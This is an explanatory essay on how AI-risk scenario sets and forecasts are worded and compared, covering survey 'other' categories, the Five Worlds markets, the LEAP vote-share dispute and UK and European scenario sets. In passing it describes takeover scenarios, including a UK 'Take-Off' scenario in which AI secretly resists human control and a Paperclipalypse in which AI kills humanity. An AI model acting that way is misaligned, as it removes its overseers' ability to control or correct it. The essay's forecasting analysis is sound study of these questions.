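### What a large "other" leaves unsaid

"Other scenarios" had the highest median of the six options. It made the list formally complete, because any catastrophe that fits none of the five named scenarios belongs there. But answers for "other" aren't comparable between people, because two researchers who both gave it 20% might have had entirely different scenarios in mind. Some respondents described theirs in free-form comments, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up.

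The size of "other" also depends on how many scenarios the list names. If the team had added a sixth, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, researchers would have moved some probability out of "other" without changing their minds about the future. Two surveys with different lists therefore can't show whether researchers have become more or less worried about the unknown.

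Changes in the probabilities assigned to named scenarios call for similar caution. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggested that these respondents may now expect other scenarios to happen first, without necessarily considering a rapid rise in AI capability any less plausible. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

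### How the medians entered a public database

Michael Aird had created a public spreadsheet of existential-risk estimates in connection with his work for Convergence Analysis, and he added the six medians to it. The spreadsheet built on a literature review by SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox. *Key concepts*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, recounts the history of that review.

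Aird put the survey's figures on a separate sheet for conditional estimates. This helps readers avoid confusing the survey's 10% with Ord's estimate, also about 10%, for an existential catastrophe by 2120 from AI with the wrong goals. Ord's figure is the chance that such a catastrophe happens, whereas the survey's 10% is a scenario's share of the probability, given that a catastrophe has happened.

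Estimates on the same sheet can still differ in meaning. In the May 2020 version, the AI category lists Ord's 10% next to the median estimate from a 2008 conference, 5% for human extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI. It also lists Christiano's estimate that a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. This isn't the probability of an event, since many small losses could reduce the expected value as much as one rare disaster. Aird also recorded Christiano's remark that he had made the number up. On the front sheet, Aird warns that most estimates within a category are not of exactly the same thing, and that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers.

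The spreadsheet shows how far arithmetic can make estimates comparable. For eight estimates of the total risk from all causes, it converts each probability p over n years into a probability per century, on the assumption that the risk is the same every year:

century probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(100/n)

The 2008 conference estimate was a 19% chance of extinction over the 92 years to 2100, which converts to 20.5% per century. The average of the eight converted figures is 18.2%. The conversion accounts for the different deadlines, but the estimates still cover different events. Ord estimated existential catastrophe, and the philosopher John Leslie estimated extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees gave "no better than fifty-fifty" odds that our present civilisation would survive the century. A civilisation can collapse without humanity dying out or losing its potential for good. Leaving out Rees's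 figure would lower the average to 13.5%. CSER advises against combining such estimates without carefully checking how they might interact.

### Five worlds from three questions

*Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, takes its format from theoretical computer science. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo named five possible worlds, each corresponding to a different answer to some unsolved problems about computation and cryptography. His worlds can't overlap, because they are competing mathematical claims and one of them is already true. But the AI worlds depend on laws and human choices as well as technology. Aaronson and Barak concentrate on extreme cases and accept that the future may mix several worlds, move from one to another, or fit none.

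Their worlds come from a short series of questions. The first is whether progress in AI stalls. If it does, the world is AI-Fizzle, in which AI still has a significant impact but falls short of current expectations, much as nuclear power fell short of earlier ones. If it doesn't, the second question is whether civilisation will recognisably continue. Whether or not it does, the last question is whether things turn out well or badly.

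| | Turns out well | Turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation recognisably continues | Futurama | AI-Dystopia |
| Civilisation does not recognisably continue | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |

In Futurama, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, people use it as a tool, and it reduces poverty. AI-Dystopia has the same technology but also mass surveillance, huge job losses and a tiny rich elite. In Singularia, AIs improve themselves without human help and act like "benevolent gods" toward people. In Paperclipalypse, similarly powerful AIs are hostile or indifferent to people, and people go extinct.

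Like Critch and Russell's tree, this one gives a partition only if every question has a clear answer, and the last question is the least likely to have one. Aaronson and Barak say that some people could call the same future Futurama that others call AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked which scenario included a world where we all become cyborgs, Aaronson replied that "Cyborgia" was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. Another commenter, Isaac Grosof, cared less about what happens to humans than about whether anyone has a joyful and interesting life. If AIs replaced people and flourished, he would call it Singularia, even though it would fit the written description of Paperclipalypse because humans had gone extinct.

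The descriptions also contain details that the questions don't require. This makes it hard to place a future in which people are comfortable but permanently powerless, which also fitted neither of Kasirzadeh's types. Civilisation has changed beyond recognition, so the tree leads to Singularia or Paperclipalypse, but the AIs aren't quite the benevolent gods of Singularia, and humans haven't gone extinct as they do in Paperclipalypse. Yudkowsky objected to a different detail, that the AI has one strange and specific goal, such as making paperclips. He thought an AI with a thousand different desires could be just as deadly. Barak answered that the single goal was only the "canonical depiction" of Paperclipalypse, not a requirement. A forecaster who took it as a requirement would have given the scenario a lower probability than one who also counted AIs with many desires.

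A commenter on *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, a discussion page for the post, made the broader criticism that the categories seem well separated because the representative worlds are far apart. The commenter argued that two almost identical worlds that differ in a single human decision could end up in different categories. This is probably true, but it makes the outcome hard to predict rather than making the names vague. A tiny difference in aim can decide whether a penalty kick that hits the post goes in, and everyone can still see whether it was a goal. The cyborg case is a more serious problem for comparing probabilities.

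### Three sets of percentages for the same five names

Aaronson and Barak chose not to assign probabilities to their worlds, but users of forecasting sites have done so. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) collects forecasts for 1 January 2050. Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money called mana. A share in a scenario pays one mana if that scenario wins, so a price of 0.3 mana corresponds to a probability of 30%. Two of its markets ask about the five worlds, and both are due to close in 2150. Moderators will decide Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, and the market's creator will decide Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*

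| | Metaculus, 2050 | Manifold, moderators decide, 2150 | Manifold, creator decides, 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| People taking part | 230 | 77 | 69 |

After 15 more people joined on Metaculus, Futurama stood at 30.6%, AI-Dystopia at 24.4% and Singularia at 19%, which left 26% for the other two together. These changes are small. The two Manifold markets differ much more in their probabilities for Paperclipalypse, although they use the same five names and the same year.

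### Who decides, and by what rule

The moderators' market will resolve "based on the opinions" of whoever moderates the site in 2150, so traders are forecasting what those moderators will say. The creator of the other market wrote a more detailed best-match rule. If none of the five worlds fits, the market resolves to the closest one, even if the fit is poor. In borderline cases the creator may divide the payout among several worlds.

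A best-match rule assigns every possible future to one of the listed scenarios, but it changes what each number means. The 30% for Paperclipalypse is the probability that the creator will consider it the closest of the five scenarios to what happens, even if a few million people survive without any power.

Dividing the payout changes the meaning again. Suppose a trader expects a 20% chance that the creator declares Futurama the only winner, and a 40% chance that the creator splits the payout equally between Futurama and AI-Dystopia. A share in Futurama is then worth:

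20% × 1 + 40% × 0.5 = 0.4 mana

The site would show 40% for Futurama, though the trader gives a 20% chance to a clear Futurama and a 60% chance to a future with some Futurama in it.

The creator also plans to be guided by the market's percentages when making the decision, but to depart from them if they seem mistaken or manipulated. That makes the rule partly circular, because traders can profit by predicting what other traders will do, regardless of what happens with AI. The creator admits that the market is "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market".

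Traders soon found cases that don't fit a single named scenario. One asked what happens if there are multiple gods, "some benevolent and some less so". If one AI looked after half the world and another killed everyone in the other half, the creator could split the payout between Singularia and Paperclipalypse. The moderators' market has no stated rule for mixtures, so the result would depend on which outcome its moderators considered more important.

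Another trader asked whether it would count as AI-Fizzle if people never built superintelligence because a third world war made them stop trying. Someone called this "a very technical form of AI fizzle". Aaronson and Barak had wondered in their post whether AI could fizzle "by political fiat", so their idea might allow for a halt for non-technical reasons. But both markets summarise AI-Fizzle as AI not having a huge impact, and a nuclear war fought over the race to build AI would be a very large impact. If that war killed everyone, the best match might be Paperclipalypse, summarised as "AI causes our extinction or similar". In the 2020 survey, the same future would have counted as "War".

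AI-Dystopia's threshold is also unclear. One trader asked whether "great harm" meant something like a more addictive TikTok or a close call with extinction. Another wondered how to tell a dystopia caused by AI from one caused by increasing automation in general, with AI playing only a background part.

### Separating meaning from date, crowd and thin trading

The gap between 7% and 30% might seem to show that traders in the two Manifold markets define Paperclipalypse differently. The history of the creator's market suggests a simpler explanation. Since the number of traders only grows, it puts earlier versions in order:

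| Traders | AI-Fizzle | Singularia | Paperclipalypse | Singularia and Paperclipalypse together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 5% | 23% | 22% | 45% |
| 51 | 20% | 33% | 16% | 49% |
| 55 | 0.7% | 34% | 9% | 43% |
| 69 | 6% | 19% | 30% | 49% |

Paperclipalypse fell from 22% to 9% and then rose to 30% while its description stayed the same. That 21-point rise within one market is almost as large as the 23-point gap between the two markets, so the gap alone is weak evidence that their traders understand the name differently.

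These prices reflect little trading. Trading in the creator's market totaled about 5,800 mana, roughly the starting balances of six new users, who receive 1,000 each. In the other market, a single bet of 2,000 mana made up about a fifth of all trading.

In an ordinary market, traders would close such a gap for profit. If both prices were available at once, someone could pay 7 to bet on Paperclipalypse in one market and 70 to bet against it in the other. That costs 77 and returns 100 if both markets agree on the result. But the traders would have to wait until 2150 for the money, a return of about 0.2% a year, and if the bet on extinction won, nobody would be left to collect.

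The combined figure for Singularia and Paperclipalypse was much steadier. It stayed between 43% and 49% in the creator's market, and it is 45% in the moderators' market. The two markets also have identical figures for Futurama and AI-Dystopia. So traders roughly agreed on how likely civilisation is to change beyond recognition, and differed almost entirely on whether that would turn out well. With so few people trading, some of the agreement could be luck. Still, merging neighbouring scenarios can give a more dependable number when their separate figures are unstable.

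The difference in dates affects only some of the comparisons. If humanity is extinct by 2050, it will still be extinct in 2150, so a consistent forecaster can't give Paperclipalypse a lower probability for the later year. The difference in dates therefore can't explain why Metaculus has 16.5% and the moderators' market only 7%, though it could explain why the creator's market is higher than Metaculus. This rule doesn't apply to Futurama, because a world that is Futurama in 2050 could become any of the others by 2150.

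Forecasts differ even within one site. On Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, the median of 44 forecasters is 1%. Extinction from AI by 2050 would also meet that condition, so if one group had answered both questions and taken Paperclipalypse to mean extinction, its median on this one should have been at least 16.5%. Perhaps forecasters used the name more loosely when they had to assign every possible future to one of five scenarios, or perhaps the 44 thought extinction less likely than did the 230 who answered the five-scenario question.

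How the answers are combined could matter just as much. The mean of the same 44 forecasts is 19.1%, so a few people must have given very high answers. The percentages for the five worlds add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Separate medians seldom do, so Metaculus probably averages or rescales them. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) has a forecast of 2% from 142 forecasters, but it covers only a short period and assumes that AGI arrives. Without the individual forecasts, the effects of meaning, crowd and method can't be separated.

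### A list with fifteen named options

Naming more scenarios might seem a way to reduce vagueness. Yudkowsky tried a much longer list for the good outcomes. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* asks for the reason, and it has attracted 593 traders and about 370,000 mana in trades, far more than the markets on the five worlds. He wrote fifteen possible explanations, lettered A to O, and a catch-all for something wonderful that none of them describes well. The leading options were:

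| Why things turned out okay | Probability |
|---|---|
| J. A simple method "just works", such as training an AI on human data to be kind | 19% |
| I. Progress is gradual enough for people to solve each problem safely in turn | 18% |
| Something not well described by any listed option | 16% |
| C. Making the first dangerous AI safe is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 9% |
| M. People get AI to do the safety research for them | 9% |

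Yudkowsky's catch-all is only slightly smaller than the median for "other" in the 2020 survey, even though his list names three times as many scenarios. He notes that the catch-all's meaning may change if he adds options, so its percentage could fall because the list has grown.

The extra options also create more overlap. If gradual progress gave people time to train a kind AI by a simple method, both I and J would be correct. Option O, in which early AI makes civilisation saner and better coordinated, has a note that it doesn't necessarily exclude the others. When one trader suggested a balance among AIs and humans as a further reason, another replied that this seemed to be option H and that a number of the options overlap.

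Yudkowsky warns of another effect, in which people tend to assign more total probability to a category when they are asked about each of its many subcategories. Fifteen stories with happy endings can make a happy ending seem more likely than it is. The market avoids part of this problem because it is conditional on an okay outcome, so its percentages are shares of that outcome. But the effect could also distort the shares. An explanation with five versions on the list may get more probability than an explanation with only one, for that reason alone. AI disappoints in only one of the five worlds, and dividing that world into three kinds of fizzle might have raised its total probability.

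"Okay" has a demanding definition. The outcome must achieve at least 20% of the value of the best possible future, and people alive today must not die or suffer another awful fate. In *Manifold If okay AGI why*, a forum discussion of the market, one participant asked why 20% should be okay and 0.00002% not. A tiny fraction of the universe could still provide a wonderful life for everyone now alive. The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, was that the threshold is "arbitrary and personal". Someone with a lower threshold would be dividing 100% among a larger set of futures, including many in which AIs keep most of the universe for themselves. Option L, in which civilisation collapses and a wiser one replaces it, is an exception, since it counts as okay even if many people now alive die.

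Another participant in the discussion tried to turn the options into a proper partition. She rewrote each story in her own words, asked what someone who expected it should do now, and merged the stories with similar answers. This produced five groups and an "other" category, and she added up the market's probabilities for each. For the largest group, at 32%, the answer was to take current language models very seriously, and "other" had 22.6%. She conceded that people might not find the groups mutually exclusive, and that the market's probabilities, which came from trades on Yudkowsky's wording, might not apply to her versions if they differed too much from the originals.

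## Wording the question so that the answer is a probability

A percentage next to a scenario's name is a probability only if the forecaster answered a question about probability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published percentages for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. It described them as the chances that experts gave each scenario, but it had asked the experts to predict the result of a future vote.

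### Three levels of progress by 2030

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report the institute's first three surveys of 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. In one question, the experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The descriptions cover abilities such as these:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
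|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student, but breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run labs | Autonomous labs with human assistants quickly improve things like solar cells | AI finishes years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
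| Novels | Drafts need heavy rewriting | Mainstream publishers could release them after normal editing | They are good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Housework | Robots in some homes load a dishwasher slowly, with occasional help | Robots do it in any US home as fast as most people, without help | Robots do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

An ability counts if an AI system has it, even if regulation or habit keeps people from using the system. The computing must cost no more than a suitable professional earned in 2025 for the same working time, so a program that wrote superb code but cost more to run than a programmer's salary would not count. The system must also typically be at least as reliable as professionals doing that work were in 2025.

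The institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress" (LEAP is the panel's abbreviation). To find the answer, it plans to ask the panel to choose in December 2030, or to ask a similar panel if this one is no longer available. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid and 28% slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

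### A belief, a verdict and a vote share

The first version of the institute's report presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote might also give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

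The pseudonymous writer titotal (2025) took up the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, which separates three questions:

- Belief: how likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- Verdict: how likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- Vote share: what percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked for the vote share, but it described the question in a footnote as one about the probability of the panel's choice and presented the answers in the main text as beliefs.

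These questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, the expert gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid". If it isn't, the expert still sees a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then:

23% × 90% + 77% × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% = about 36%

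More than two-fifths of that 36% comes from futures in which the panel is wrong. Even an unbiased panel that errs 10% of the time in either direction would have a 28% chance of choosing "rapid". Because the expert considers rapid progress unlikely, the panel has more opportunities to choose "rapid" wrongly than to miss rapid progress.

A forecaster's probability of rapid progress equals their probability that the panel will announce it if the panel is certain to be right, or if its two possible errors cancel out. titotal claims that they are equal only in the first case. But if the forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it and a 3% chance of announcing it falsely, the chance of an announcement is also about 23%. Someone who saw only the published answer couldn't know that the errors had cancelled out.

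### How the scoring rule changes the best answer

A vote share is a quantity rather than an event, so the forecaster has to choose one number to represent several possible results. Suppose the same expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. The best single prediction depends on how the institute scores predictions.

Under mean squared error, the penalty is the square of the distance between the prediction and the result, so large misses are especially costly. The best answer is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

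23% × 90% + 77% × 20% = about 36%

Under mean absolute error, the penalty is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, and the best answer is 20%. Predicting one percentage point above that would reduce the error by a point if progress is rapid and increase it by a point if it isn't, and the expert thinks the second case is more than three times as likely.

titotal's example of an imagined panel of 57 contains a slip that doesn't affect the argument. titotal gives the best answers as 20 and 11 people, but the vote counts printed in the post, 49 if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't, would give 21 and 13. The post's answers fit counts of 51 and 11, which are 90% and 20% of 57 to the nearest person.

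The institute uses mean squared error for predictions of this kind, so 36% was the best answer. But many of its other questions asked for medians, and a panellist who gave a median here too would have answered 20%. The question's instructions were little help in choosing between the two. They mentioned an "intersubjective metric", which scores people by comparing their answers with one another, and referred panellists to a separate tab for the versions that the institute might use.

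The chance of a "rapid" verdict and the expected share of "rapid" votes are both 36% only because the example uses the same 90% and 20% for each. If instead the panel's majority were always right but 30% of its members always disagreed with it, the chance of a "rapid" verdict would be 23%, the same as the expert's belief, while the expected vote share would be 23% × 70% + 77% × 30%, or about 39%.

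### What an answer of 23% could mean

It's also possible to work backwards from the published figure. Treat the average answer as one expert's, and assume that this expert gave the best answer under mean squared error. If the expert expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress was rapid and 20% when it wasn't, the answer implies a belief of only 4%:

(23% − 20%) / (90% − 20%) = about 4%

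The published 23% could also come from an expert who thinks rapid progress is about 38% likely (23% / 60%), if that expert expects 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody to report it when it doesn't.

The institute's original description would have been right if everyone on the panel were going to recognise the correct scenario. The vote share for "rapid" would then be either 100% or 0%, and the best prediction under mean squared error would be the expert's own probability that "rapid" is correct.

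This also solves a puzzle that Bouchard raised. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted again. The result will be close to 0% or 100%. Bouchard therefore reasoned that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%, and someone who gives it a 49% chance should answer 0%. That is correct if answers are scored by mean absolute error, but under mean squared error they should answer 51% and 49%. Few people would think to predict 51% when they are sure the result will be far from 51%.

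At least one forecaster, David Mathers, misread the institute's question. He wrote in the discussion of Bouchard's post that he had thought the question was about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. The institute kept this question, but in a later survey it excluded from the analysis a question about AI in schools that forecasters had interpreted in opposite ways.

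### Whether the slow scenario is slow

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. The list has no option for stagnation, and even the slow scenario includes household robots and AI that can do a good deal of professional work. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and put the chance of it happening by 2030 well below 0.1%. She was concerned that presenting the slow scenario as the minimum would lead respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

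As evidence, she cited a Metaculus forecast that a reliable, general household robot would arrive in mid-2032. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the slow scenario's robots are in only some homes and need a consistent environment and occasional guidance.

Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied that some people had taken the opposite view, that the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy and colleagues summarise it as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". So one reader can take the same description to mean something close to AGI while another takes it to mean the AI of 2025. If AI improved modestly by 2030, Bouchard might say that it had fallen short of slow progress, while a reader who thought slow progress was already complete might choose moderate. The scenarios therefore fail the filing test, the first of the five tests of precision.

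The words "best matching" are meant to cover futures that fit none of the descriptions. As under the best-match rule in the Five Worlds market, a complete halt in AI progress counts as the slow scenario and a superintelligence counts as the rapid one. The institute left these words out of parts of its report and its public announcement. Someone who read in those places that slow progress had a 28% chance would picture robots loading dishwashers, although some of the experts may have been thinking of futures without such robots.

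Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, doubted that the missing option had much effect. He argued that the slow scenario's 28% suggested most respondents did not see it as a high bar. Bouchard answered that if the figure had been 95%, someone could just as easily have argued that the wording had not affected respondents. She is right that answers to one version of a question can't show whether its wording biased them. AI Impacts found the gap between "tasks" and "occupations" only because it asked about both. A similar test here would give half the panel a fourth option, such as no significant improvement since 2025.

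### The institute's corrections and defence

Murphy agreed to restore "best matching". After a further exchange with titotal, the institute also corrected three references to the question, and it now describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The new description matches the wording of the question, but it can't show which question the respondents thought they were answering.

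The institute still defended asking about a vote. It wants to measure the experts' accuracy, and people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas a vote has a definite result. Murphy added that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. The institute had tested versions with a section on current abilities, but these also added to the burden on respondents.

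Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, gave the example of Bob, who will call the world rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is of little use, but he can still usefully forecast what his colleagues will say. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which is supported by several pieces of evidence.

Karger's last point is fair. The dispute is about one of 18 questions, and the experts' forecasts of electricity use or investment don't depend on it. But few of the other questions are about AI progress in general, so people are likely to quote this result on its own.

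The example of Bob is less convincing. As titotal replied, two people can both give a "rapid" verdict a 50% chance for different reasons. One thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, while the other thinks the panel will choose at random. Readers can't tell these two views apart from the forecasts alone.

The institute could score accuracy and ask for beliefs in the same survey. The next question asked directly for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would reach each of six levels, from a leading brand of windshield wipers to the rise of humans. The institute told respondents that it would not resolve this question because it was inherently subjective, and instead offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations. The experts gave a 32% chance that AI would have at least the impact of a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press,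 and readers can take that figure as a belief.

### Predicting other people's answers separately

The institute had already asked for beliefs and predictions of other people's answers separately in its 2022 tournament on existential risks, which Rose Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute. For events after 2030, the 169 forecasters gave their own probabilities and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. The institute rewarded accurate predictions of the others' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring, because it would have to wait decades to check the forecasts of the events.

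With both numbers, the institute could compare what people believed with how well they predicted other people's answers. The median expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. Among the fifth of experts who were best at predicting others' answers, the median was 0.24%.

The lower number comes from a group of only five people, so it may not be reliable. Superforecasters also did better than experts at this task mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Hadshar warns that there isn't enough evidence that this skill carries over to long-range forecasting.

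### The same scenarios in a second survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reuses the three progress scenarios in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and reports the answers as probabilities. On average, economists gave a 38.6% probability to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid.

The figure for rapid progress is lower than the panel's 23%, as we would expect if the vote-share wording had inflated the earlier number. But the respondents also changed, from a mixed panel to 69 economists. The new question isn't entirely clear either. Karger and colleagues describe it in one place as each respondent's probability that the world will end up in a scenario, and in another as a judgement about which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match.

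The distinction matters because the survey also asked for economic forecasts under each scenario. Combining these into an overall forecast requires weighting them by the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Suppose the expert in titotal's example expects economic growth of 4% a year with rapid progress and 2% without it. Weighting these by the expert's 23% belief in rapid progress gives an overall forecast of about 2.5%. Weighting them by the 36% chance of a "rapid" verdict gives about 2.7%, which is wrong because the expert's growth forecasts depend on what AI can do, not on the panel's verdict.

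### Percentages and odds

People can also give very different numbers for the same belief depending on the form of the answer. Bouchard recounts a finding the institute published in 2023 about human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of 1 in some number and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

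The two versions differed in more than the form of the answer. Odds make a tiny probability easier to express, since 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067% as a percentage, and people who prefer whole numbers have no option between 0% and 1%. The examples may also have suggested that very small numbers were normal. The comparison doesn't separate these effects or show which median is closer to what the respondents believed.

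Murphy treats this as a difficulty in measuring low probabilities rather than an effect of how a question is phrased. If he is right, the difficulty should matter much less for the progress scenarios, whose figures are in the tens of percent, than for extinction estimates. Bouchard's summary doesn't identify the respondents, and people with forecasting experience might have shifted less. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so some people do give very small numbers when asked for a percentage.

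### Questions that keep the answers apart

The remedy that titotal suggests is to ask for the belief directly and then add at least one question that the institute can score. The following set builds on that suggestion and includes an option for stagnation and a check on how respondents see current AI:

1. Which of the abilities in the slow scenario do AI systems already have?
2. In your own judgement, how likely is it that AI capabilities at the end of 2030 will best match each of these descriptions: no significant improvement since 2025, slow progress, moderate progress, rapid progress? Your answers must add up to 100%.
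3. How likely is it that each description will be the panel's most common choice in December 2030? Allow for the chance that the panel is wrong.
4. If you think at the end of 2030 that progress has been rapid, what percentage of the panel do you expect to agree with you? If you think it hasn't, what percentage do you expect to choose "rapid" anyway?

The institute should publish the answer to question 2 as the chance of rapid progress, with the words "best match" attached. An expert who answers 23% there and 36% in question 3 expects the panel to lean towards "rapid", and readers won't mistake this for a belief that AI will advance quickly. The institute could score question 3 as soon as the panel votes, but to score question 4 it would also have to ask the same people in 2030 how fast they thought progress had been.

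Four questions take longer to answer than one, and titotal would drop the third or the fourth if the set proved too complicated. A survey of the general public might need only the first two.

For events that may be extremely unlikely, such as extinction, the institute could show every respondent the same examples of rare events, then ask a random half for percentages and the other half for odds. A large gap between the two medians would be due to the answer format.

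## Matching scenario sets that carry no probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's three scenarios of AI progress came with percentages, though people disputed what the percentages meant. Many scenario sets written for governments have none, so a reader can compare them only by matching their contents. The Government Office for Science published its latest five scenarios in June 2026, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five in July 2025. Both sets include a scenario called "take-off", but the two scenarios differ in ways that matter to anyone who wants to assign a probability to "take-off".

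### Building scenarios by morphological analysis

Both organisations used morphological analysis, a method for exploring how several uncertain factors might combine. It has four steps:

1. Choose the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict.
2. Set two or more possible values for each factor.
3. List every combination and discard the incoherent or implausible ones.
4. Write up a few of the remaining combinations as stories.

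Analysts can reduce the work in the third step by comparing values two at a time. The Government Office for Science's first set came from 32 combinations of the two extremes of five factors: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. These combinations contain 40 pairs of values from different factors, and ruling out one pair removes all eight combinations that contain it. Testing the pairs left 13 combinations, on which the experts voted.

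For the 2026 update, the team made labour displacement a separate factor and scored all six factors from 1 to 5. This allows 5⁶ = 15,625 different profiles, though the team doesn't report how many it considered. It rewrote the 2023 scenarios, merged two of them and added Augmented Growth. The headings of the new scenarios give these scores:

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
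|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but cheap AI and its misuse spread widely | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues and AI mostly helps people do their jobs | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Progress continues and AI replaces many office workers | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
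| Take-Off | AI surpasses experts and secretly resists human control | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each scale runs between the plausible extremes for 2030, so AI that scores 1 for capability is still much more capable than the AI of 2026. The scores are also approximate. For example, Slow Burn scores 3 for access in its heading but 2 in an annex that compares the new scenarios with the old ones. The scenarios can still overlap, so they do not form a partition, and none has a stated likelihood.

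The annex also shows why we can't simply apply a scenario's probability to its successor in the next edition. Take-Off developed from a 2023 scenario called "AI on a Knife Edge", but it scores 1 for safety, while the earlier scenario scored 4.

### The European set and its climate model

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, chosen for their relevance to decisions. It tried to make them as causally independent as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and gave four examples of the rules it used. Those four alone would leave 210 combinations. The team grouped the combinations it kept into about ten narratives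 and, after feedback from 20 experts, published five scenarios with two endings each.

The final set leaves out some plausible futures because the team discarded "irrelevant" combinations. It dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy. Another rule excludes futures without an AI treaty in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Those two conditions contradict each other only if the leading developer is American, so the rule also removes futures in which China has a clear lead. Someone who divided 100% probability among the ten endings would leave none for these excluded futures.

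The Centre for Future Generations names the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways as one of its inspirations. These pathways combine broad stories about society with modelled figures, so that different teams of climate researchers can start their calculations from the same assumptions. A team can estimate how much the planet would warm under one pathway without estimating how likely that pathway is.

The think tank followed this example by giving each scenario yearly figures for the computing power used in the largest training run and for AI's performance on a test of AI research tasks. In principle, an observer could use these figures to check which scenario the world is following. But the method notes and the story don't always agree. In the notes, training compute in the Take-off scenario grows 3.5-fold a year at first, then more slowly. In the story, published in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and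 colleagues, 2025), it grows more than fivefold a year. Fourfold growth would be above the first figure and below the second.

### Matching the two sets factor by factor

Climate teams can share one set of pathways, but these two AI projects chose different factors. The closest equivalents are:

| UK factor | European factors | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Economically useful agents; automated AI research | The UK scale compares AI with people, while the second European factor measures faster research |
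| Access | Clear front-runner; narrow US lead over China; powerful open-weight models | The UK score combines them |
| Security | Guardrails against misuse; a method for giving AI its developer's goals | The UK score combines disobedient AI with obedient AI that criminals use |
| Adoption | None of the nine | The European team treated it as a result of other factors |
| Job displacement | None of the nine | The same |
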